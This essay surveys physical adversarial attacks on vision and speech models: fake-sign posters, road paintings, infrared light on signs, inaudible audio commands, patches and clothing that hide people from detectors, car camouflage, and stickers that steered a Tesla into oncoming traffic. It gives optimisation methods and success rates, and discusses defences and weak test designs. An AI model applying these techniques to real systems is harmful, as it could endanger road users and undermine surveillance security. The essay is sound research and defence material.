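In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) say that imitations of shadows, snow, stickers or weathering are often easy to spot. A newer approach, described by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, uses an image generator to make posters that look like street art or advertising but that a sign detector reports as traffic signs. This reverses the stop-sign attack of Eykholt and colleagues,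 because it succeeds when the detector finds a sign that isn't there.

DiffSign, the method of Ma and colleagues, adjusts the generator's inputs to minimise the sum of two losses. One falls as the detector's confidence in the chosen sign rises. The other falls as the picture comes closer to a description from which they have removed the sign's usual features, for instance by replacing the word "STOP" with a ghost. Without the first loss, success in simulation dropped to 0.9% for stop signs. Without the second, it stayed at 88.6%, but the word "STOP" often came back into the picture. So the second loss does little to fool the detector, but it helps keep people from noticing the sign.

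They filmed the posters outdoors from up to 30 metres away, and the detector reported the chosen sign in 83.3% of frames overall. The rate for the speed-limit posters stayed above 96% in sun, cloud and darkness, while the rate for the stop-sign poster fell from 85.4% in sunshine to 47.8% at night, possibly because it was barely visible on camera.

Ma and colleagues also showed pictures to 121 people. Only 21% thought the DiffSign image contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary one. Most people also found the image unlikely to appear in daily life, but 41% thought it likely, a clear improvement on the 12% to 18% for three earlier attacks. The questions were about single images, so the answers do not show how many drivers would notice such a poster or think of reporting it.

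The method seems to work because people and detectors rely on different features. In a further test with 100 people, Ma and colleagues removed one feature of the stop sign at a time. Without the text, 19% of people recognised a stop sign, but the detector still found one in 82% of images. Without the usual shape, the figures were 35% and 62%. Ma and colleagues therefore suggest building detectors that rely more on text. An attacker would then have to put the lettering back, and people would recognise the sign.

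### Pictures that resolve from one viewpoint

A pattern can also exploit the different positions of the camera and the onlooker. *DARTS* (2018) proposed signs made by lenticular printing, the technique behind postcards that change when tilted. A driver would see one sign, and a camera mounted at a different height would see another. The researchers put three such signs on an indoor surface and photographed them from different angles, and their classifier correctly identified the sign visible from each angle with high confidence. *DARTS* stresses that a person looking from the camera's position would see the same sign as the camera.

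Shuvo and Hossain's *PHANTOM* (December 2025) applies the idea to the road surface, using anamorphic art, the kind of pavement painting that looks stretched from most places and three-dimensional from one. The art is meant to make a car's object detector report a vehicle on an empty road.

The geometry follows from similar triangles. Suppose the camera is at height H and the painting should look like an upright object of height h at distance d. The line of sight over the top of the imagined object meets the road farther on, so the painting has to extend beyond d by

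L = d · h / (H − h)

and its far edge has to be wider than its near edge by the factor H / (H − h). If h is half of H, the painting is as long as the distance to the camera, and its far edge is twice as wide as its near one. The formula also shows the limits of the trick. As h approaches H, the painting becomes infinitely long, so nothing as tall as the camera's own height can appear in full. And since H and d both enter the formula, the picture is correct for only one camera height and one distance.

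All the results come from the CARLA simulator, where Shuvo and Hossain drove a car towards the painting at 20 to 50 miles per hour and measured the share of frames in which the detector misread it with high confidence. Under good conditions, the illusion began to work within about 10 metres, and the share of misread frames reached 100% before the car was 7 metres away. They chose the painting's dimensions using one detector and tested it on four others. Faster R-CNN reported the false vehicle in every frame from 9 metres, while RetinaNet did so only at 6 metres.

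The abstract gives a success rate of over 90% under optimal conditions, but the average over the range from 3 to 9 metres was about 71% in sunshine, 63% at night and 56% in rain. In a second simulation, cars that had detected the false obstacle sent emergency messages to others nearby. The worst-case age of safety information rose from 170 milliseconds to 287 with 60 vehicles and to 321 with 120.

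Shuvo and Hossain did not paint the pattern on a real road. They also say that people would take it for ordinary road markings, but they did not show it to anyone. The claim is doubtful for people in the car, because their eyes are near the camera and they would probably also see something like a vehicle, at least for a moment. A pedestrian would see a long, distorted picture of a car, which may look harmless but not much like a lane marking. A radar or laser scanner could show that the road is flat, though Shuvo and Hossain note that these sensors add cost and complexity.

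### Projected and infrared light

An attacker who uses light does not have to touch the object and leaves nothing behind once the light is off. *VIPA* (2026) describes patterns that a projector casts on an object to mislead several classifiers from several viewpoints, and calls the result visually stealthy. Zimmer and colleagues, discussing projectors in general, consider the light required far from stealthy. A test with observers could settle the disagreement. In principle, a person at the scene can see whatever an ordinary projector shows the camera, and daylight washes it out for both.

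Infrared light avoids the first problem. People see wavelengths up to about 760 nanometres, but many camera sensors also respond to near-infrared light from 780 to 1,000 nanometres and record it as red, purple or magenta. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) put a spinning arm with infrared lights in front of real traffic signs. The arm turns so fast that a camera records a glowing disc or a pair of glowing sectors across the sign.

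They filmed the signs for 30 seconds each time and counted the share of frames that a classifier got wrong. In indoor tests on a stop sign, from 5 to 20 metres away, one classifier failed in at least 99.70% of frames at every distance, while another failed in 40.69% to 100%. On a 30 km/h sign, the classifiers failed in only 2% to 17% of frames at 5 metres, depending on the classifier and the pattern, but in 41% to 100% from 10 metres onwards. With the lights off and the arm still turning, both classifiers recognised both signs.

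Kühr and colleagues argue from physics that people won't notice their attack, because the infrared light is invisible and the spinning arm looks almost transparent. The camera must lack an infrared filter, and they chose one without it. Each exposure must also last at least one full turn of the arm, or the camera records only part of the shape. Exposures in bright daylight are too short for this, so the attack only works in dim light. Even in the night tests, one pattern's success rate on the stop sign fell to 0.21% at 15 metres because the camera did not capture the whole shape.

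Zimmer and colleagues instead project a fixed infrared pattern, so their attack does not depend on the exposure time. They can also aim for a particular wrong label, such as a speed limit in place of a stop sign, and report success rates of up to 100% in physical tests, including from a car moving at up to 30 km/h. Their lamp has a fixed power, so its effect weakens as the surroundings get brighter. They too assume a camera without an infrared filter, the simplest defence against invisible light. They argue that many carmakers leave the filter out because it costs money and makes cameras worse in poor light, which is also when the attack works best.

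Sensors outside the visible range can also defeat a visible disguise. Surveillance systems often combine ordinary cameras with thermal ones, and Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, point out that an attack's success against the ordinary camera alone may be weak evidence that it would fool the whole system. A shirt print that passers-by take for fashion must also work in the thermal image.

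### Sound that people do not hear

In psychoacoustic masking, a loud sound makes quieter ones inaudible if they are close to it in pitch and time. MP3 compression uses this effect to discard sounds that listeners would not hear. For each moment and frequency, a model of hearing gives a threshold below which an added sound should go unnoticed. An attacker can keep the perturbation under these thresholds, so that it is strong where the music or speech is loud and absent where it is quiet. The limit on the perturbation is then based on human hearing, whereas no pixel norm follows human vision in this way.

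*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) took this approach, but tested the effect of a room only in simulation. A room adds echoes, and the microphone may be anywhere, so *Imperio* (2019) randomly varies the room's shape, how long its echoes last, and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone during optimisation. This is expectation over transformation applied to sound. As with pictures, making a perturbation more robust makes it harder to mask, because it usually has to be louder to survive echoes.

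In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), one of the first tests with sound played aloud, researchers gave up on making the attack inaudible. They selected six clips that a speech recogniser transcribed as the attacker's phrase every time, so the 100% success rate describes those clips and not the method in general. Twenty-five people listened to each clip. For one clip, 32% noticed something abnormal, and for another the share was higher, but they put it down to fuzzy music or a bad phone connection. The researchers then told them to listen for a hidden phrase and gave them a list to choose from. For five of the six clips, only one or two people picked the right phrase.

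Listeners thus failed to understand the command even when they noticed that something was wrong. Masking should make the perturbation harder to notice, but not impossible. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 people judged 82% of the original recordings to be clean, compared with 36% of the recordings with a masked perturbation. Masking worked much better than limiting the perturbation's Euclidean length, but most of the masked recordings still sounded wrong to people listening for faults.

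An attacker can also cover the attack with a separate sound. In *Disappeared Command* (2022), three of ten volunteers sensed some kind of message in a clip, and none did after the researchers added masking music. Ten people are too few to estimate reliably how often this would work.

Sound above about 20 kHz needs no cover, since people cannot hear it at all. A speech recogniser does not normally process such frequencies either, so the attack relies on a flaw in the microphone. Let m(t) be a recorded command and let it vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone:

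s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(ωt)

A perfect microphone would pass on only ultrasound, which later filters remove, but real microphones distort slightly and add a small multiple of s². Because cos²(ωt) equals ½ + ½·cos(2ωt), the squared signal contains ½·(1 + m(t))², and expanding this gives a term in m(t) at ordinary speech frequencies. The recogniser then transcribes a command that no one in the room could hear. The transcription may be correct, so the attack exploits the microphone more than the model. A microphone that blocks ultrasound before the distortion occurs defeats this attack, but the same defence doesn't work against a masked perturbation, which lies among frequencies that the microphone has to let through.

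## Patches, clothing and painted vehicles against object detectors

The stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues fooled classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. Surveillance cameras and cars need object detectors, which also locate the people and vehicles in a scene. Detectors are harder to evade because they make many overlapping predictions, and a single correct one is enough to reveal the attacker.

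### Suppressing every box

YOLOv2, an older detector that researchers still use for comparison, divides a picture into a grid of cells 32 pixels wide and proposes five boxes for each cell. A picture of 416 by 416 pixels therefore gets 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 boxes. Each box has a position, a width and height, an objectness score (the estimated probability that it contains any object) and a score for every class, such as person or car. Software then drops boxes that score below a threshold and merges those that overlap heavily.

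Several boxes usually cover the same person. Suppose three of them score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.4. A patch that pushes the first score down to 0.1 achieves nothing, because the detector still reports the second box. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, therefore minimised the highest score in the picture:

L = L_obj + α · L_nps + β · L_tv, where L_obj = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

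Here p₁ to pₙ are the objectness scores of all the boxes. Once the highest score drops below the second highest, the second becomes the maximum, so the optimisation lowers each of them in turn. L_tv is the smoothness term of Sharif and colleagues. L_nps simplifies their printability score to the sum of each pixel's distance from the nearest printable colour. Thys and colleagues set the weights α and β by trial.

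They also tried including the score for the class "person" in the loss. One of the resulting patches looked like a teddy bear, and the detector reported a teddy bear. Such a patch may work poorly on a detector that hasn't been trained to recognize teddy bears.

### From cardboard to cloth

Thys and colleagues computed their patch by running the detector on photographs of pedestrians and pasting the patch onto the centre of every person it found. They varied the patch's size, brightness and contrast at random, added noise and rotated it by up to 20 degrees. Because the detector located the people, they needed no hand-labelled pictures. An intruder could compute a patch the same way from footage of the building they want to enter.

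With the patch pasted into test photographs and a threshold of 0.4, the detector found only 26.46% of the people it had found without it. It found 87.14% with a patch of random noise and 77.58% with a patch computed to lower the person score alone. The researchers also printed their best patch, about 40 cm square, and filmed people holding it. The printed patch seemed to work well when held in the right place, but the researchers gave no success rate. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a very different design.

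A sheet of cardboard stays flat, whereas a shirt wrinkles as its wearer moves. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, printed the cardboard patch on a T-shirt and found that it hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in only 18% of video frames. Wrinkles move neighbouring parts of the print in different directions, and no rotation, tilt or change of size reproduces this. They modelled it with a thin plate spline, a formula for how far each point p = (φ, ψ) of the print moves:

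Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σᵢ cᵢ · U(‖p̂ᵢ − p‖), with U(r) = r² log r

One such formula gives the horizontal movement and another the vertical. The terms with a₀, a₁ and a₂ shift, stretch or slant the whole print. The sum bends it around control points p̂ᵢ, whose movement has to be measured. Xu and colleagues filmed a person in a checkerboard T-shirt, used software to find the corners of the squares in each frame, and matched the corners between frames. They added the measured deformations to the transformations they averaged over. Instead of a printability term, they used a formula fitted to predict how each colour will look in print.

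The new T-shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 57% of frames when physically worn, and in 74% when the researchers added the print to the video digitally. They also designed a shirt to fool both YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN. At each step, they gave more weight to the detector the shirt was fooling less, so that it would work against both.

A print on the chest does little to fool a detector when the camera is behind the wearer. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) report in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* that the success rate of earlier clothing could drop sharply when the viewing angle changed. They designed a texture that covers a whole garment of any shape, and made T-shirts, skirts and dresses that fooled detectors from several angles.

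### A car in camouflage

A car's surface is curved, and a camera never sees all of it at once. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed a camouflage for a whole vehicle using scenes from the CARLA simulator. Their renderer wraps the texture around a three-dimensional model of the car and calculates how it reflects light from each camera position. An ordinary renderer gives no usable gradient at edges where one surface hides another, because a pixel there switches abruptly between the two surfaces. They blurred these edges slightly so that the gradient could pass from the image back to the texture.

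The smoothness term acts on the car's entire texture and would gradually wipe out the pattern on parts the camera cannot see at that moment, so the researchers updated only the visible parts. They also blanked out random blocks of the texture during the optimisation so that the attack could not depend on a few small areas that might be covered.

Their loss considers every box that overlaps the car sufficiently, whatever label the detector gives it. With the scores S₁, S₂ and so on, it is

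L_det = (log Σᵢ exp(Sᵢ))²

For boxes with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, a loss based on the maximum would act only on the first box, whereas this loss acts on all three, with weights of 42%, 35% and 23%. Another term in the loss weakens and evens out the detector's internal responses to the car. Liu and colleagues say that this helps the camouflage transfer to unknown models, because different detectors form similar internal responses. Removing the term lowered success by 13 to 15 percentage points on unknown models and by 19 points on the models used in the optimisation, so the term clearly helps the attack, but the test doesn't show that it helps transfer in particular.

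The camouflage also had to work on several detectors whose gradients conflicted. Suppose one model's gradient for two texture pixels is (3, 1) and another's is (−3, 1). The first components cancel, so the average is only (0, 1). Liu and colleagues adjusted the gradients to be perpendicular and equally long, which in this example gives about (2.24, 2.24) and (−2.24, 2.24). The average is then (0, 2.24), more than twice as strong in the direction the gradients share. They did this separately for small blocks of the texture, since the gradients may align on the roof but conflict on a door.

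The physical test used a 1:18 scale model car wrapped in printed film and photographed at various angles and distances. Each photograph counted as one trial, and the attack succeeded if the detector's confidence fell below 50%.

| Detectors | Success in the simulator | Success on the scale model |
|---|---|---|
| The four used in the optimisation (YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T, ViTDet) | 76.81% | 65.71% |
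| Other convolutional networks | 82.08% | 72.76% |
| Other vision transformers | 79.99% | 70.63% |

Convolutional networks process a picture by combining small neighbourhoods of pixels, whereas vision transformers compare distant parts of it directly. Attacks do not usually do better on unknown models than on the models used to compute them. This one probably did because the team chose four substitute models with gradients as dissimilar as possible, which made them hard to fool together.

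These results show strong transfer, but a scale model is easier to control than a full-size car. At one metre it fills as much of the picture as a real car at 18 metres, without the weather, dirt and motion a real car would meet.

### How the choice of trial changes the rate

The T-shirt was 17 percentage points less effective in the physical test than in the digital one, and the car was 9 to 11 points less effective. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the drop they measured to differences between simulated and real scenes. The usefulness of such a comparison depends on how both tests were run, because the same patch's success rate can vary greatly with the camera's position.

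*AdvScene* (May 2026) tested printed patches on seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, each photographed from about 300 positions. Each photograph counted as one trial, and the attack succeeded if a vision transformer gave the object the attacker's chosen label. This physical test used a classifier, so its success rates do not carry over to detectors, but patches meant to fool detectors are also seen from different positions.

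| Distance | Less than 15° from straight ahead | 15° to 45° | 45° or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.57% | 30.22% | 0.19% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.71% | 48.96% | 66.89% |
| 3 m or more | 24.70% | 20.24% | no figure |

The overall rate was 45.26%, but it was 63% in photographs taken from close by and straight ahead, and less than 25% in those taken from three metres away. The high rate at a steep angle between 1 and 3 metres does not fit this pattern, but with only seven objects, one or two unusually favourable ones could account for it.

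A common digital test pastes a tilted copy of the patch into a picture. In the close, steep-angle group, this method predicted a success rate of 59.85%, although the printed patches almost never worked. *AdvScene* rebuilds the scene in three dimensions from photographs and fixes the patch to the object's surface, and it predicted 0.00% for the same group. Its overall prediction of 45.96% almost matches the measured rate, partly because its errors cancel out. From three metres onwards, it predicted 42.17% and 34.79% for the two angle groups, far above the measured rates. The researchers therefore rely on the method mainly at shorter distances.

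They used it to test two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, on rebuilt scenes of everyday objects and of roads. Detectors miss some unaltered objects, so they subtracted each detector's failure rate without the patch from its rate with the patch. If a detector misses 30% of ordinary signs and 50% of signs with a patch, the patch accounts for 20 percentage points. The patch's effect faded faster with changes in view on the road scenes than on the everyday objects. It also depended on the direction of the camera's movement, since a car passes a roadside sign on one side only. Two detectors that reacted alike in the view used to compute the patch could differ in other views.

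Without a control patch, researchers can mistake the effect of covering part of a person for the effect of the adversarial pattern. When Bagley and colleagues tested the 2019 cardboard patch digitally on YOLOv5x, a larger and newer detector than YOLOv2, average precision fell from 100% to 80.65%. A control patch of random pixels lowered it to 88.40%, so the adversarial pattern accounted for less than 8 percentage points of the drop. In their physical tests, the detector's confidence also fell with distance when there was no patch.

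Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the detector's confidence threshold. In the test of the camouflaged car, a confidence of 45% counted as a successful attack, but a detector with the 40% threshold that Thys and colleagues used would still report the car.

In *AdvScene*, patches computed without expectation over transformation almost never worked outside the original view. Adding only simulated blur and noise barely helped, and most of the improvement came from simulating changes of angle, size and position. The printability term had little effect, and the smoothness term helped only slightly. For the camouflaged car, however, removing the smoothness term made the attack 13 to 14 percentage points less effective in the simulator. The term may matter more on a large curved surface, which the camera sees from all sides, than on a small flat patch.

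### Tracking and infrared cameras

Surveillance systems rarely rely on a single frame. They usually link detections into a track, a record of where one person has moved, and can keep the person's identity through a few missed frames. In their April 2026 review, Dela Cruz and colleagues argue that an attack that hides someone in individual frames may therefore have little practical effect.

If the T-shirt's 57% success rate applied independently to each frame, the wearer's chance of staying hidden for ten frames in a row would be 0.57¹⁰, or about 0.4%. The wearer would almost certainly trigger an alarm that needs only one detection. If the alarm needed ten consecutive detections, the chance of triggering it in those ten frames would be only 0.43¹⁰, or about 0.02%. Successive frames are similar, so detections and misses come in runs and neither figure would hold exactly. But the same shirt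 could be useless against one system and effective against another, so the per-frame rate alone is not enough to predict whether it will work.

An attacker can also try to make a tracking system swap the identities of two people or follow someone who isn't there. Dela Cruz and colleagues give the example of PapMOT, a printable patch from 2024 that attacks the links between detections. They recommend measuring whether each track stays with the right person, in addition to counting missed boxes.

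Ink does not necessarily change how much heat a shirt gives off, so researchers have tried to evade thermal cameras with heated elements and with patches designed for both visible and thermal cameras. The review also describes clothing from 2026 that the wearer can activate with heat, so a test of the inactive garment would show nothing unusual. Dela Cruz and colleagues propose testing in five stages: single digital images, physical tests in a laboratory, changes of camera and distance, tracking over time, and combined visible and thermal cameras. They say most studies cover only the early stages.

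### Defences against patches

One defence is to train the detector on adversarial examples. Bagley and colleagues describe this as somewhat effective, but say that attackers have found it easy to get around. Another is to clean the picture before detection, for instance by smoothing away fine noise. Attackers have adapted by giving each region of the perturbation a single colour, which leaves little fine detail to remove. The coarse patches of Bagley and colleagues have a similar structure, though they did not test them against a cleaning defence. Expectation over transformation also defeats some defences that transform the picture at random.

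A system can also check one model against another. For example, a depth model estimates how far away each part of the scene is. If it shows a solid object on the road where the detector finds nothing, the disagreement should raise suspicion. Simulations by Liu and colleagues show how this defence might fare against an adaptive attacker, though they were not designed to test it.

A camouflage computed against two detectors reduced Swin-T's average precision from 93.78% to 41.49%. It affected the depth model DPT much less, with an error score of 7.92. A camouflage computed against Swin-T and DPT together raised the depth error to 56.68 and still reduced Swin-T's average precision to 46.13%. An attacker who knows about the depth check can therefore defeat much of it while weakening the attack on the detector only slightly.

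A checking model that the attacker does not know may resist the attack better, but not reliably. Liu and colleagues also ran a version of the attack against a detector and a segmentation model, which assigns a label to every pixel. They then tested the camouflage on two segmentation models not used in the optimisation, measuring how closely the area each marked as a car matched the real car. The match fell from 84.41% to 63.20% for SAN, which still found much of the car, and from 85.14% to 27.05% for MaskFormer.

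Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest that surveillance systems combine several partial defences, such as a hardened detector, an alert when a track breaks off suspiciously, and a comparison of visible and thermal images. They warn that many apparent improvements disappear when the camera, the distance or the object carrying the pattern changes.

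## Attacks on finished products

Driving software and surveillance systems combine image models with other components. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes these components in a Tesla Model S running software from 2018. The lab's researchers had broken into the computer of their own test car and could read the data passing between its programs.

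In that car, software first compresses the brightness range of each camera picture to suit the neural networks. Other programs use the networks' outputs to track vehicles and lane lines and to map the surroundings. They filter out false lane lines, keep a history of earlier lines and check certain values before using them. A controller then finds the car's position on the map and decides how to steer. The car also has radar and ultrasonic sensors.

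Any of these stages can catch a model's error. Radar may detect a vehicle that the camera missed, tracking can fill in a few missed frames, and a stored road map may contain the speed limit that a sticker hides. Some errors hardly matter, for instance when the software only displays the speed limit and the driver chooses the speed. But the later stages can prolong an error by keeping a false detection in memory after the camera stops reporting it.

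### Three levels of success

An attack succeeds at the model level if the model gives the wrong output, such as "Speed Limit 45" for a stop sign. It succeeds at the system level if the product then does the wrong thing, such as driving past the sign without stopping. A system-level success may still cause no physical harm, for example if the junction is empty.

An attack on a speech assistant can also succeed against the recogniser but fail to achieve the attacker's goal. If a piece of music contains a hidden command to unlock a door, the recogniser may transcribe the command correctly, but the assistant may ask for a PIN before acting. Even if the door unlocks, the attacker gains nothing unless someone is at the door to enter.

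For one approach to one sign, the chance of harm through the attack is

P(harm) = P(model error) · P(system error | model error) · P(harm | system error)

If the probabilities are 90%, 20% and 10%, their product is 1.8%, so an attack that looks nearly perfect in a test of the model would seldom hurt anyone.

The three probabilities must refer to the same kind of trial, but published rates often don't. Tests of models usually count each frame as a trial, while tests of systems count each whole drive past an object.

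*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier finding that attacks causing a detector to miss objects more than 70% of the time can have no effect on a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control. It therefore calls for closed-loop tests on real hardware, in which the car acts on the model's output and the next camera image is taken from the car's new position. Recorded video can't provide this, because the recorded car follows the same path whatever the model outputs.

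In surveillance, the outcome often also depends on a guard. Dela Cruz and colleagues point out that an attacker can flood a system with false detections to distract its operators. The detector might still find the intruder in every frame, so the attack would fail completely on a test that counted missed people.

### Wipers that react to a picture

A neural network controlled the Tesla's automatic wipers almost directly. It took images from a wide-angle camera behind the windscreen and returned a number between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of water on the glass. The wipers could start once this number passed a threshold. Traditional systems instead use an optical sensor that measures how much light the wet glass reflects.

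The Keen Lab researchers could submit pictures and read the score, but they treated the network as a black box, partly because some of its layers existed only as compiled code. Every query took at least a second, which ruled out most ways of estimating a gradient. Estimating a single gradient by changing one pixel at a time would take 1,228,800 queries, or about two weeks, for a picture of 1280 by 960, the size the car's cameras record.

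The researchers turned to particle swarm optimisation, which needs no gradient. It starts with a set of random candidates, in this case 50 noise patterns. In each round, every candidate moves partly towards its own best version so far and partly towards the best version found by any candidate. This raised the rain score of one dry-weather picture from 0.0113 to 0.8204, though people could hardly see a difference. When the researchers fed the altered picture to the car's computer, the wipers started and ran very fast.

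An attacker cannot alter every pixel of the view through a windscreen, so for the physical test the researchers displayed patterns on a television and recorded the scores the car's system gave to the camera images. Scattered black and white dots had little effect, probably because the camera could not resolve them. A coarser texture resembling water or stone worked as well as sprinkling water on the glass. The attack worked on the complete system, but it only turned on the wipers in dry conditions.

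Tesla replied that the television had stood directly in front of the windscreen, where no driver would encounter one, and that the result was not a safety issue. It added that the automatic setting was still in beta and that drivers could operate the wipers by hand. The objection to the television is fair, although the researchers suggested that a screen at the roadside or on the back of another vehicle might also work.

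### Traffic signs and memory

A traffic sign leaves the camera's view before the car reaches the place where the sign applies, so commercial sign recognition systems commonly store each detected sign and its location. This memory is a serious obstacle for an attacker who wants to hide a sign.

Suppose the camera takes n usable pictures of a stop sign during the approach, and a sticker hides the sign in each of them with probability p. If the car stores the sign after a single correct detection, the sticker has to work in every picture, which happens with probability pⁿ when the pictures are independent. Under the same rule, an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there needs only one success. If the false sign fools the detector with probability q in each picture, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

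| Pictures during the approach | Hiding a real sign, 90% success per picture | Creating a false sign, 10% success per picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

Over 20 pictures, the attack that seems strong usually fails, while the one that seems weak usually succeeds. As with the T-shirt, both effects would be smaller because neighbouring pictures are similar. A system that requires several detections before it stores a sign would be harder to fool with a false sign but easier to fool with a hidden one.

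Because the car stores the signs it reads, a hiding attack also has to work from the first point at which the car could have read the clean sign. Printed patches are often weakest from far away. A patch that works perfectly in the last ten metres still fails if the car has already stored the sign.

In the drive-by test by Eykholt and colleagues, the classifier labeled a stop sign with stickers as a speed-limit sign in most frames but not all. If it labeled even one of the other frames "Stop", a car that stores a sign after a single sighting would record both signs at the same place. The car's behavior would then depend on its rule for handling conflicting signs, which no test of the classifier covers.

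Attacks from the research literature have achieved 100% success against certain functions of certain commercial sign-recognition systems. But they do not carry over reliably to other systems, and the overall success rate is much lower than academic results suggest. Memory is probably a major reason for this. The 100% results show that being a finished product does not make a system safe, but a buyer could not use them to predict how another manufacturer's car would react to the same sign.

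*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported consistently fooling a car's commercial perception system in real driving conditions. The researchers had no access to the model, and they designed their perturbations to speed-limit signs to be less noticeable to people. They claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, but Keen Lab had published its wiper experiment a few months earlier, so the claim is safer if limited to traffic signs.

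### Lane lines that are not there

Keen Lab first tried to stop the Tesla from detecting a real lane line. Strong noise around the line in a digital image made the line disappear from the car's output, but weaker noise barely changed the result. Patches on a real road also removed the left line from the car's display, but the researchers thought a driver would notice even the smallest patches that worked. They concluded that the lane recognition was robust, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

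They then looked for the opposite error, detecting a line that isn't there. A network that can recognise a worn line from a few remaining pieces might also accept marks that were never part of a line. Adding three tiny squares to a camera image was enough for the car to detect a lane with high confidence. They also put a few small stickers on the ground at a crossing. The car, which was steering itself, mistook them for the continuation of its right-hand line and drove into the oncoming lane.

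Making the lane detector robust against one kind of error had apparently made it more prone to another. Raising the threshold for detecting a line produces fewer false lanes, but the detector then misses some worn lines, which are far more common than attacks. The report shows that the attack can work, but it gives no number of trials, so the success rate is unknown.

In *Too Good to Be Safe*, Jing, Tang and colleagues, some of whom worked at Keen Lab, studied the weakness more systematically in the same car model and software version. They assumed an attacker who owns such a car and can experiment on it before placing markings for other cars to encounter. This preparation is demanding, but the attack doesn't need to transfer to a different network as long as the victim's car runs the same one.

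They looked for markings that were hard for people to see but produced a clear lane in the network's output, and scored each candidate on both. Of the five search methods they compared, particle swarm optimisation again did best. It found a marking that produced a false lane in all five of their test pictures, but the scores ranged from 107.64 on a dirty, cluttered surface to 579.11 on a clean one, evidently because a clean road has fewer other marks to interfere with the detection of a faint line.

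For the physical tests, the researchers drove towards white stickers on the ground and recorded 60 outputs from the lane detector. The detector detected the false lane in both bright and dark surroundings, and a single sticker was enough. Stickers running straight along the road produced a clearer lane than stickers set at an angle.

Jing and colleagues switched on automatic steering at a crossing and let the car drive through at an average of over 40 km/h. It followed the false lane 5.1 metres to the side and continued in the lane for oncoming traffic, without any action by the driver. The attack therefore succeeded against the driving system, whereas the tests of false lanes in pictures had covered only the model. They describe one such drive in detail and do not give a success rate for repeated drives.

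Both sets of experiments used software version 2018.6.1. If an update replaces the network, only a new test on the updated car could show whether the weakness remains.

### A patch that steers the car over many frames

In the crossing experiments, the car had no real lines to follow at the decisive moment. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack*, instead attacked lane keeping with a patch on the road that looks like dirt. They had to solve a problem that does not arise with a photograph of a sign. Every steering correction moves the camera, which changes how the patch looks in the next frame:

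pictureₜ = camera(positionₜ, patch)

positionₜ₊₁ = drive(positionₜ, steering(pictureₜ))

The patch affects each picture directly, and also indirectly by changing the earlier steering that led to the car's current position. A patch optimised for a car in the middle of its lane may therefore stop working once it has pushed the car half a metre to the left. The optimisation has to account for the car's changing position. Expectation over transformation similarly covers many views, but here the attack itself determines which views occur.

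In preliminary tests, the patch made a state-of-the-art lane-keeping system leave its lane in as little as 1.3 seconds. A gentle drift is enough to do this. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side, so it would have to drift sideways at an average of about 0.65 metres per second. At 100 km/h, that means an angle of less than one and a half degrees to the lane.

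The full study, *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2021), found a collision rate of 100% in different scenarios, including with automatic emergency braking. Emergency braking is a separate safety function, but it can help only if it recognises an obstacle in time, and a car that is drifting sideways may not have the obstacle in front of it until late. The collision rate applies to the scenarios the researchers chose and is not an estimate of how often a patch on an arbitrary road would cause a crash.

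### Whether the driver can step in

Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's replies alongside its findings. Tesla wrote that the false lane was "not a real-world concern" because drivers can override the system with the steering wheel or brakes at any time and should always be ready to do so. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, nevertheless praised the research as "Solid work by Keen, as usual", according to the South China Morning Post.

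When Jing and colleagues later sent Tesla their own results, the company confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour and again stressed that the driver must pay full attention. It mentioned no plan for a fix.

Tesla accepts that the system fails but argues that the driver can prevent the outcome. In response, Jing and colleagues calculate that the car needed 0.918 seconds to move 5.1 metres sideways, while drivers take 1.20 to 1.35 seconds to react to something unexpected. They add that people are likely to pay less attention when the car is steering itself.

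The figure of 0.918 seconds looks too short. At 40 km/h a car covers 10.2 metres in that time, twice the sideways distance, so it would have to travel at 30 degrees to its original course from the start. A real swerve begins gradually, so an attentive driver would probably have somewhat longer. But even two seconds would leave well under one second to correct the steering after reacting, and the 1.3 seconds that Sato and colleagues measured is no longer than an ordinary reaction time. A driver can therefore guard against a slow drift on an empty road, but is a poor safeguard against a sudden move towards oncoming traffic.

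Shuvo and Hossain simulated a road painting that looks like a vehicle to a car's detector. The illusion began so close to the car that it left 0.4 to 0.6 seconds to react at 30 to 40 miles per hour, and 0.18 seconds at 50. Because a safe manoeuvre needs 1.5 seconds, they conclude that the car would have to brake hard, which could cause a rear-end collision.

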